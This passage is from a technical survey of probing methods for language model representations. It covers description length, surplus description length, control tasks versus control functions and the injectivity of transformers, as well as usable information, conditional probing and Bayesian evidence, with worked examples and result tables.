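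Their objection to description length is theoretical. For a simple model with p weights and n labels, the cost of the model is roughly

(p / 2) log₂ n

when n is large. The representations don't appear in this formula. The same linear probe would therefore cost the same on a trained network as on a random one, and any difference in codelength would come from how well the probe fits the labels.

This doesn't describe what Voita and Titov measured. With 950,028 labels, the formula assigns about 10 bits to each weight. Their pruned probe on layer 1 has about 40,000 weights, and the whole message, including the labels, takes 85 kilobits, so each weight takes up at most about 2 bits. They also used MLPs, for which the approximation may not hold. Ray Choudhury and Kalra restrict their argument to simple probes with plenty of data, and say it isn't a general criticism of the method.

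### When more data changes the ranking

Another problem is that the ranking of two representations can depend on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain this by plotting a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. Ordinary probing measures the height of this curve at one point, while the online codelength is the area under the curve up to that point. If the curves for two representations cross, the ranking under either measure can change with the number of labels.

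They give a theoretical example in which each input is a string of zeros and ones, and its label is 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones. The example compares two representations of the input. One is the correct label, flipped with some probability, and the other is the original string. If the probability of a flip is 10%, a probe quickly reaches 90% accuracy with the noisy label and never improves further. With the original string, it does no better than guessing until it has enough examples to work out which positions matter, and then it gets everything right. The noisy label therefore has the shorter code on a small dataset, while the original string has the shorter code on a large one.

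Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length as a replacement. The researcher first chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which she would consider the task solved. If L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i labels, the surplus is

surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where the sum runs over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Only the loss above the tolerance counts, so the total stops growing once the probe is good enough. An ordinary codelength keeps growing as long as the representation leaves any uncertainty about the labels.

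We can apply this to representations A and B from the earlier worked example, with a tolerance of 0.4 bits per label. A's first 100 labels take 2.0 bits each to send, the next 100 take 0.5, and the rest take less than 0.4. Its surplus is 100 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.1 = 170 bits, and sending more labels won't change it unless the loss rises above 0.4 again. B's labels still take 0.5 bits each at the end, which is above the tolerance, so the researcher can report only that its surplus is higher than the 520 bits counted so far.

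The same thing happens with ELMo. The next table ranks its layers on part-of-speech tagging with 461 and 474,838 labels, using a tolerance of 0.1. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Surplus | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |

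With 461 labels, layer 0 has the shortest code, although it contains no information about context and none of the probes is close to solving the task. With the larger dataset, layer 0's code is by far the longest. The surplus doesn't rank the layers correctly on the small dataset either, but researchers can tell from the lower bounds that it's too early to rank them. Whitney and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the number of labels a probe needs to reach the tolerance, which was about 238,000 for layer 1.

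Voita and Titov's ranking of the layers agrees with the result for the larger dataset, so the criticism doesn't overturn it. The criticism matters more for small studies such as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, which used samples of 300, fewer than the number of labels at which layer 0 came first.

Surplus description length depends on the tolerance instead of the dataset size. In the example with the flipped labels, the noisy representation leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. It wins if the tolerance is 0.5 bits, because a probe reaches that level almost immediately, but it can never succeed if the tolerance is 0.1 bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance. This is sensible for their goal of choosing a representation for practical use, but it is less clear what loss would show that a network has learned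 a property such as parts of speech.

Donoway and colleagues' excess description length needs no tolerance, because it subtracts the final probe's own loss on new data. A researcher can compute it from any dataset, but its value again depends on dataset size, because a probe trained on more labels usually reaches a lower loss. Donoway and colleagues show that it approaches the surplus above the best achievable loss as the data grow, provided training finds a nearly optimal probe.

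### Later uses of the method

Codelength can also provide evidence against a proposed representation. *EigenNoise* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2022) used it to test word vectors built from a simple model of word frequencies, without any training text. When the vectors were frozen, random vectors gave shorter codelengths. When training could adjust the vectors along with the probe, the codelength of the frequency-based vectors fell by more than half, while that of the random ones hardly changed. The second result shows how useful the vectors are as a starting point for training, but is only weak evidence of what they contained beforehand.

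Some recent studies use codelength because of the problems with accuracy. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to look for features of speech sounds, because a probe may be just as accurate with random labels or an untrained network. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses codelength because ordinary probing results depend heavily on the probe's settings. Both report compression relative to the uniform code, although the second inverts the ratio.

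A compression figure needs a baseline as much as an accuracy figure does. The variational code compressed Voita and Titov's random labels 19-fold on ELMo's layer 0 and 11-fold on layer 1. Someone who saw only those numbers might think that ELMo encoded the random labels. Comparing them with the real labels showed the difference, since on layer 1 the code compressed the real labels 60-fold and the random ones only 11-fold.

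*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* includes a control task, and by its standard a selective probe should need at least about as many bits for that task as the uniform code. This standard is reasonable if the random labels don't repeat predictably. It would be too strict for Hewitt and Liang's control task, because a probe can compress those labels, and ELMo would fail it at every layer.

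Sun and colleagues applied their probe to five open language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The probe used the five highest word-importance scores to predict whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. When the text contradicted the model's memory, the best explanation method typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source. This method replaces one word at a time with a blank and measures the change in the model's output. A method based on the attention head that most favours the answer removed about 17%, while two widely used alternatives each removed about 9%.

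Those percentages are estimates of mutual information. Sun and colleagues added codelength because such estimates don't penalise complexity and can overfit, but the two measures showed similar trends. With only five numbers per example, the probe probably had little to memorise, so penalising its complexity made little difference. The probe also read explanation scores instead of the models' activations, so the result is about how informative the explanations are, not what the models encode.

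## If larger probes estimate information better, why restrict them?

The remedies so far penalize a probe's capacity. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead for using whichever probe performs best, however large. They then show that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model.

### The case for the best available probe

People usually describe probing as finding out how much information a representation h contains about a property Z. The natural measure of this is the mutual information, H(Z) − H(Z | h). Since H(Z) is the same whichever network a researcher studies, she only needs to estimate H(Z | h). A probe gives her an upper limit on it, because

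cross-entropy of the probe = H(Z | h) + K

where K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the tags and the probe's estimates. K is the number of bits the probe wastes by being imperfect. It is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other, so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy of the probe

In the earlier example with two tags, the miscalibrated probe gave an estimate of 0.48 bits, while the true value was 0.53. A probe that ignored h and always answered "50% noun" would give 0. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, but the miscalibrated probe's is tighter because it predicts the tags better.

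A weak probe can only underestimate the information in h, so limiting a probe's capacity risks making the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn to predict tags from h if h contains the information it needs.

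Pimentel and colleagues' argument supports using the probe that gives the most accurate probabilities, which isn't always the biggest, although they write in one heading that bigger probes are better. The bound holds for the average cross-entropy over all text, not for the cross-entropy on the training data, which a huge probe can reduce to almost nothing by memorising. For each estimate, they train 50 MLPs of different depths and sizes, choose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and report its cross-entropy on a separate test set.

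### A perfect probe would measure the language

The second half of the argument rests on an assumption about uniqueness, that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, ever produce the same vector. If so, h identifies the sentence S it came from, and some function recovers S from h. The data processing inequality, which implies that computing one thing from another can't add information, then applies twice:

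I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; S recovered from h) = I(Z; S)

The first inequality holds because the network computes h from S, and the second holds because the recovery function computes S from h. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all of its terms are equal, and the representation contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

Hewitt and Liang made a similar point about lossless representations for tasks where the input determines the answer. The result here also covers ambiguous sentences such as "I saw her duck", where the uncertainty in a perfect probe's predictions would exactly match the ambiguity of the sentence.

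If BERT, ELMo and an untrained network all give every sentence its own vectors, a perfect probe would get the same score on all three. Comparing a model with a random baseline, or one layer with another, would never show a difference. The score would be I(Z; S), which describes how far English sentences determine the parts of speech of their words. A researcher could measure this property of English without any network.

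### Does every sentence have its own representation?

Pimentel and colleagues defend the uniqueness assumption by arguing that there are infinitely many more vectors of real numbers than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. But this shows only that there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own. A network that ignored word order would still compute the same vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

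Later work gives the assumption better support. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. The proof treats the distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a line has no area. It isn't zero for all weights, because the paper constructs weights that give the two prompts different final vectors. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

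Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical vectors at any layer of any model. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models and again found no collisions.

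They also built the recovery function, an algorithm called SIPIT. At each position in a text, it runs candidate tokens through the network until one reproduces the stored vector, then moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 without an error, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. It needed the network's weights and the vectors at every position. Recovering a whole prompt from its last vector alone should be possible in principle, but nobody has an efficient method.

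The proof doesn't quite establish what Pimentel and colleagues assumed. BERT reads a sentence in both directions, whereas in a decoder-only model the vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The vector for "love" is therefore the same in "love is blind", where it is a noun, as in "love your neighbour", where it is a verb. Only the last vector depends on the whole text. For a word in the middle, a perfect probe would measure how far the text up to that point determines the property, which would still be a fact about language.

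Another gap is numerical precision, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a vector can take only finitely many values. If sentences can be any length, some must share the same vector, which is called a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this by assuming exact real numbers and a maximum length. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theory to every layer and tested the effect of less precise activations. It found no collisions in the Llama and Qwen models with 8 bits per number, but a few with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

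So the assumption seems close to true in practice, but different vectors can still be hard for a probe to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues found that their two closest prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.620 in the last layer. Von Strauss found that the hardest pairs became harder to separate as the text got longer. *TIDE* (2026) reports that tokens with similar, poorly trained input vectors can stay nearly indistinguishable throughout a network, and that the problem is worst for numbers. A probe might need enormous weights or an enormous amount of data to exploit such small differences.

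Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can't be due to missing information. This is right for the input text and anything that follows from it. It also means that mutual information can't explain why probes succeed on some networks and fail on others.

### What limited data changes

A perfect probe also needs unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, accept that the earlier argument failed to account for this. They replace mutual information with the amount of information that a learner can extract after seeing N labelled examples:

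Bayesian mutual information = cross-entropy without h − cross-entropy with h

The learner starts with a prior over possible probe weights and updates it on the examples. The measured information is the difference between two cross-entropies, so it depends on how good the learner's predictions are and can be negative.

Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner believes they have a two-in-three chance of matching. Before seeing the first coin, the learner gives the second a 50% chance of heads, for an average log loss of 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, the learner expects a match with probability two-thirds, but the coins match only half the time, so the average log loss rises to 1.08 bits. The true mutual information is zero, but the Bayesian mutual information is −0.08 bits, because seeing the first coin made the learner's predictions worse.

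Processing can also help such a learner. BERT may rearrange the information in a sentence so that a probe needs fewer examples to find it, even though BERT adds none. If the data is unlimited and the family of probes includes the true probabilities, this advantage disappears and the Bayesian quantity converges to ordinary mutual information.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted learning curves for parts of speech and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets ranging from a single word to the whole treebank. One of their representations assigns a random vector to each word type. On English parts of speech, these vectors were far less useful than fastText's with little data, but nearly caught up with enough. This fits the theory, because both kinds of vector identify the word and nothing else. On English dependency labels, BERT and two related models had negative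 values with very few examples, because the probes overfitted and made worse predictions than those based on label frequencies alone. FastText's values stayed positive throughout.

A single estimate from a large probe therefore depends on both how much information the representation contains and how hard it is to learn to extract it. This also affects the baseline that Pimentel and colleagues proposed in place of control tasks.

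### Control functions and gain

A control task changes the labels, while a control function leaves the labels alone and changes the representation. It takes h and discards part of it. Pimentel and colleagues use functions that discard the context, by working out which word h belongs to and returning a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in the process:

gain = I(Z; h) − I(Z; f(h)) = H(Z | f(h)) − H(Z | h)

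where f is the control function. Because f(h) is computed from h, the data processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. It equals the information that h adds for someone who already knows f(h).

This avoids the objection that random labels remove ambiguity from the task, because the real labels stay in place. But the argument about perfect probes still applies to the gain. If h identifies the sentence and f(h) identifies the word W, the gain becomes I(Z; S) − I(Z; W), which is the information the rest of the sentence adds about the word's tag. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this quantity also describes the language and not the network.

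In practice, nobody has to build the function that finds the word, because the researcher knows which word she is probing. She trains one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the fixed word vectors, and subtracts:

estimated gain = cross-entropy with f(h) − cross-entropy with h

Each cross-entropy exceeds the corresponding uncertainty by the bits its probe wastes. With K_h for the waste of the probe on BERT's vectors and K_f for that of the probe on the word vectors, this gives

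estimated gain = true gain + K_f − K_h

The estimate is negative whenever K_h exceeds the sum of the true gain and K_f. A negative estimate shows that the probe on BERT's vectors was further from perfect than the probe on the word vectors. It doesn't contradict the data processing inequality.

A poor control probe can also cause the opposite error, a positive estimate when the true gain is close to zero. Better probes reduce both errors, but the difference between the errors need not shrink with each improvement, and no experiment can measure K_f or K_h directly. Each cross-entropy gives a one-sided bound on mutual information, but the difference between the two cross-entropies does not necessarily bound the gain.

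### BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. They compared BERT with two control functions, one that returns a word's fastText vector and one that returns a one-hot vector, which they adjusted during training. The tasks were to label each word's part of speech and to name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, given both words' vectors.

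The table gives the cross-entropies and the estimated gain over fastText, all in bits. The gains come from unrounded figures.

| Language | Parts of speech: BERT | Parts of speech: fastText | Gain | Dependency labels: BERT | Dependency labels: fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
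| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

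For parts of speech, BERT beats fastText in only five languages. The gain in English is 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the tag, and the largest gain, in Korean, is 8.8%. For dependency labels, BERT beats fastText in every language, by 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that parts of speech depend mostly on the word itself, so they are a poor test of what BERT encodes about context. They also write that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than a simple baseline.

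The 12.2% figure understates the English result because it is a share of the total uncertainty of 4.48 bits, most of which the words alone remove. BERT removes more than half of the 1.00 bits that fastText leaves, and it raises accuracy from 78% to 91%. On English parts of speech, BERT's 4.4% corresponds to an increase in accuracy from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors.

A bigger problem is that the estimates depend heavily on which control function the researcher picks. A fastText vector and a one-hot vector both identify the word, so in theory they contain the same information and BERT's gain over each should be the same. For parts of speech, the estimated gain in English is 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 over one-hot vectors, and in all eleven languages the two controls differ by more than BERT and fastText do. Much of the gap between the controls comes from words missing from the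 training data, for which the one-hot probe can only guess.

The Korean gain is suspect for a similar reason. If the control function identifies the word, the true gain can't exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word is known. By counting tags in the treebank, Pimentel and colleagues estimate this uncertainty at 0.14 bits, about half the estimated gain of 0.27 bits. As they warn, counting underestimates uncertainty when many words are rare, so the true limit may be higher. But the fastText probe's cross-entropy of 0.60 bits suggests that it failed to use much of the information in its vectors.

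The estimates most reliably describe what probes could extract from these treebanks. In Turkish, for example, the probe got 92% of the tags right with BERT and 95% with fastText, even though BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the word alone if they identify the sentence. With fewer than 38,000 training words, the information was easier to extract from fastText.

### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

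Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question. They rewrite the probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(Z) − I(Z; h) + K_h

Since H(Z) is fixed, cross-entropy can be low either because the representation is informative, which makes I(Z; h) large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes K_h small. They conclude that the distinction between these two explanations is valid after all.

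Both sides are partly right. K_h can't fall below zero however well the probe learns, so learning the task never makes h look more informative than it is. But when a researcher compares two representations, one may have a lower cross-entropy only because the probe came closer to optimal on it.

Zhu and Rudzicz go on to argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. They first convert selectivity from accuracy into bits, by subtracting the cross-entropy on the real labels from that on the random ones. If the random labels are independent of the representation, this difference equals the mutual information I(Z; h) minus an error:

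error of selectivity = K_h − K_C + a constant

where K_C is the number of bits that the probe wastes on the random labels. The corresponding error for the gain is

error of gain = K_h − K_f

With the same settings, K_h should be about the same in both and cancel out. If the control function's output is also independent of the representation, the remaining terms depend only on how common each label is. A probe that does well on one criterion should then do well on the other.

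The original methods satisfy neither independence assumption. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a vector that identifies the word also determines its random label. Pimentel and colleagues designed their control functions to preserve the word's identity, and they estimate that, in English, fastText vectors supply 3.22 of the 3.61 bits needed to determine the part of speech.

The derivation can be repaired by assuming instead that both the representation and the control function identify the word. Selectivity in bits then becomes K_C − K_h − H(Z | h), and the estimated gain becomes H(Z | W) + K_f − K_h − H(Z | h). They differ by

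H(Z | W) + K_f − K_C

The first term again depends only on the language, so it doesn't affect the choice of probe. The other two do, because they depend on different abilities. K_C is high if the probe is bad at memorising an arbitrary label for every word, and K_f is high if it is bad at learning real tags from word vectors. A linear probe may be bad at memorising but still learn real tags quite well from fastText, which gives similar words similar vectors. Selectivity would favour such a probe more than gain would.

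Zhu and Rudzicz tested their claim on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, with part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. They tried more than 10,000 probe settings, varying the size, learning rate, weight decay and training time. For the control function, they replaced BERT's vectors with random ones. They measured how similarly the criteria ranked the settings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

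| Criteria compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity in accuracy and gain in bits | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Selectivity in accuracy and selectivity in bits | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gain in accuracy and gain in bits | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

They describe the agreement between selectivity and gain as high because it is about as strong as the agreement between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. But all of these correlations are close to zero. Switching from accuracy to bits changes the ranking almost completely, so the agreement between those two versions is a poor standard. The derivation also concerns selectivity and gain when both are in bits, a pair that the table of results doesn't include. Belinkov's review repeats the conclusion that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but this evidence doesn't support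 a conclusion that strong.

Some general advice was the same under both criteria. Probes did better with a little weight decay and a fairly small size, though the smallest were not always best. Without weight decay, an MLP with 40 hidden units did better than simpler probes on both criteria.

Even a perfect correlation between selectivity and gain would mean only that they lead to the same choice of probe, not that they measure the same thing. Selectivity compares real labels with arbitrary ones, while gain compares a word in context with the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues also didn't use gain to choose probes. They tuned the BERT probe and the control probe separately, each for its lowest cross-entropy. If both probes must share settings, as in Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment, a researcher can raise the gain by choosing settings that do badly on the control. Pimentel and colleagues had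 made much the same complaint about selectivity.

### What a restriction is for

The case for large probes is sound if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but few researchers who probe a network want that estimate. Pimentel and colleagues say so themselves. They acknowledge that Hewitt and Liang can be read as claiming instead that BERT makes syntax easier to extract from a sentence, and they recommend that the field study ease of extraction rather than probe size or information. A simple probe can show whether information is arranged so that other parts of a system could easily use it.

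They don't offer a definition, and warn that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate one. An MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough, so a shallow probe isn't necessarily simple.

The same problem has since appeared in causal abstraction, a method that researchers adopted partly to overcome the limits of probing. It tests whether a network follows a given algorithm. Researchers learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the value of a variable between two inputs, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including Pimentel (2025), prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof assumes,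 among other things, that every input has its own representation.

Their experiments show that restricting the map can be necessary to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn this after about 3,000 training steps. With a complex non-linear map, the model matched the proposed algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even with random weights. With a linear map, the match improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues add that the literature on probing never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

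Pimentel and Cotterell propose limiting the probe's training data instead of its form. Their learning curves show that part-of-speech labelling is hard when the probe has few examples, so they disagree with *Pareto Probing*, which had concluded that the task was too easy to be a useful test.

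## Can ease of extraction be defined and measured?

Pimentel and colleagues recommended that the field study ease of extraction, but they didn't define it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that later work on probing adopted. They give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to everyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to what the reader can do with it.

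### What a limited reader can use

The researcher begins by stating which predictors she allows. Xu and colleagues call this set the predictive family, V. In probing it might contain all linear probes, meaning every choice of the matrix A and the vector b. The uncertainty that h leaves for this family is the cross-entropy of its best member:

H_V(Z | h) = lowest average of −log₂ q(correct tag | h) for any probe q in V

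As before, the average covers all text. Usable information, also called V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty from knowing h:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

where H_V(Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach without h. The family must also allow the reader to ignore h, as a linear probe does when A is zero and only b remains. Seeing h can then never hurt, so usable information is never negative.

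Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, because its best member is then the perfect probe. If V contains only linear predictions of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is the variance that a linear regression explains.

A small example shows how processing can increase usable information. Suppose h consists of two independent numbers, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The word is a verb if u and v are equal and a noun if they differ. Together the two numbers determine the tag, so the mutual information between h and the tag is 1 bit. But no linear probe does better on average than ignoring h and assigning each tag a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear probes is 0.

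Now suppose that the network's next layer computes

r₁ = max(0, u + v)

r₂ = max(0, −u − v)

The sum r₁ + r₂ is 2 when u and v are equal and 0 when they differ. A linear probe can predict the tag from this sum, and its cross-entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero with large enough weights. The usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information is still 1 bit. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can therefore violate the data processing inequality.

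An MLP with two hidden units could compute r₁ and r₂ itself, so it would extract the full bit from either layer. The second layer makes the tag easier to extract only for probes that couldn't do this calculation.

If the family of probes is limited, two representations can both preserve the whole sentence and still get different scores for usable information. Usable information therefore avoids the problem that we learn nothing about the model from a perfect probe. The score depends on both the representation and the family of probes.

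Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information from a finite sample, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. But the guarantee can be weak. For linear prediction with inputs and outputs no longer than 1, 10,000 examples guarantee with 90% confidence that the estimate is within about 0.32 nats of the truth, but the usable information in this setting can't exceed 0.5 nats. Reducing the margin to about 0.03 nats takes a million examples.

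### Adding the representation to the baseline

Researchers often probe a representation and a baseline separately, then subtract one score from the other. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that this penalises a representation for lacking information that the baseline already has.

If a language has four equally likely tags (singular noun, plural noun, singular verb and plural verb), the tag carries 2 bits. If a word's context-free vector, B, reveals only whether the word is singular or plural, and the layer under study, h, reveals only whether it is a noun or a verb, each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Subtracting the scores therefore gives zero, even though h supplies the bit that B lacks.

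Conditional probing also trains two probes, but the second one receives both vectors, joined end to end:

conditional usable information = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h)

In the example this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The ordinary subtraction is

subtracted score = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | h)

and the two results differ by H_V(Z | h) − H_V(Z | B, h), which is how much B still helps a probe that already has h. It covers whatever the layer has lost, or has put into a form that the family can't read.

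For perfect probes, this difference would disappear whenever h identifies the word, because B would then add no information. This is why Pimentel and colleagues could define their gain as a simple subtraction. The difference matters for linear probes because a layer can encode a word's identity in a form that these probes can't use.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and to the twelve layers of RoBERTa, using linear probes and English text. The baseline was each network's own layer of word vectors. The table gives the results for RoBERTa in bits, calculated from the reported cross-entropies.

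| Property | Subtraction: best layer | Subtraction: layer 12 | Conditional: best layer | Conditional: layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
| Dependency labels | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.786 |
| Names | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.192 | 0.080 |

Part-of-speech information peaks at layer 4 and then falls by a fifth when measured by subtraction, but peaks at layer 8 and falls by less than 4% when measured by conditional probing. The later layers therefore lose mostly information that the word vectors already supply, and RoBERTa keeps most of what it has learned from context. From layer 4 to layer 12, accuracy falls from 97.6% to 96.9% when the probe receives the layer alone, but only from 97.7% to 97.5% when it also receives the word vectors. Conditional probing hardly changes the pattern for names and sentiment,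 and it reduces the decline for dependency labels by about a quarter.

Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes do better on ELMo's layer 1 because word identity is easier to read there. With subtraction, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.04 bits on parts of speech and 0.18 on dependency labels. With conditional probing, these leads shrink to 0.02 and 0.13. Word identity therefore explains part of layer 1's advantage, but layer 1 still leads on both tasks, whereas layer 2 had the higher selectivity on parts of speech.

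Differences this small are close to the estimation error. In theory, adding the word vectors to a probe's input can't raise the lowest achievable cross-entropy. But for names at layer 8 of RoBERTa, the estimated cross-entropy rises from 0.168 bits to 0.171 when they are added, and sentiment at layer 4 shows a similar increase. An error of a few thousandths of a bit is nearly as large as the 0.008-bit decline for parts of speech, but too small to explain the 0.044-bit decline under subtraction. The contrast between the methods is therefore more reliable than the exact shape of the conditional curve.

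Conditional probing removes credit only for what the chosen baseline contains. With word vectors as the baseline, an untrained network could still get a positive score, because its random layers mix in information from neighbouring words. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test an untrained network. To measure what training contributed, a researcher could use the untrained network's vectors as the baseline instead.

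### Information after a limited number of examples

Usable information depends on the best probe in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it. In practice, training also matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that what a learner can use depends both on how many functions it can express and on its inductive bias, the kinds of solution it tends to find.

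Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian mutual information includes this cost of learning. Their learner, which they call an agent, starts with a prior p(θ) over the probe's weights θ. After N labelled examples d, it gives more weight to settings that predicted those labels well:

p(θ | d) ∝ p(θ) × product of q(zᵢ | hᵢ, θ) over the N examples

To predict a new tag, it averages the predictions of all settings:

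q(z | h, d) = ∫ q(z | h, θ) p(θ | d) dθ

The agent also predicts labels without h, from label frequencies alone. With two tags and no data, it gives each tag a probability of 1/2. After four words, three of them nouns, it gives "noun" a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. Bayesian mutual information compares the cross-entropies of the predictions made with and without h.

Pimentel and Cotterell choose a prior under which the agent starts with the same predictions whether or not it sees h, so the information is zero before the first example. With unlimited examples, it approaches the usable information of the agent's family, under certain statistical conditions. If the family is flexible enough, this limit is the mutual information.

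Lossless representations then differ on this measure only before it reaches its limit. In the example with u and v, an MLP would eventually find the full bit in either layer, but it would probably need fewer examples with r₁ and r₂. Pimentel and Cotterell see it as an advantage that the measure converges to a limit, unlike a codelength.

The paper describes the agent as having no prior knowledge of the task, but the choice of prior still affects the results. It attributes BERT's negative scores on small datasets partly to a weak prior, which lets a probe with many inputs overfit. A stronger prior might have reduced the problem. The experiments also replace the average over weights with the single most probable setting, using gradient descent with weight decay to find it. In practice the agent is an ordinary regularised probe, and the learning curve is the new part.

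### How likely were the labels before training?

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, also start from a prior but ask a different question. They want to know how likely the observed labels were under the prior, before the probe had learned anything. This probability is the model evidence:

evidence = ∫ p(all labels | h, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

Here P is a probe specification, which includes the probe's form and the prior over its weights. The integral averages over all probes the specification allows.

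Suppose eight words each have one of two labels. One specification contains four equally likely rules, only one of which gets all eight labels right, so its evidence is 1/4. Another contains 256 equally likely rules, one for each possible way to label the words, so its evidence is 1/256. Both contain a rule that gets every label right, but the larger specification could have fitted any labels. A specification whose only rule gets one word wrong has an evidence of zero. The evidence therefore penalises probes that are too complex as well as those that are too simple.

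The −log₂ of the evidence is 2 bits for the specification with four rules and 8 bits for the one with 256. These are Bayesian codelengths, so the method is close to Voita and Titov's. The main difference is that Immer and colleagues choose the specification with the highest evidence for each representation, which might be an MLP for BERT and a linear probe for another representation. They call this highest evidence the representation's inductive bias for the task.

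For most tasks they allowed linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and used the evidence to set the amount of weight decay. The integral cannot be computed exactly for an MLP, so they approximated it with a bell curve around the trained weights. They tested 28 tasks, from parts of speech and tense in six languages to questions about whole English passages.

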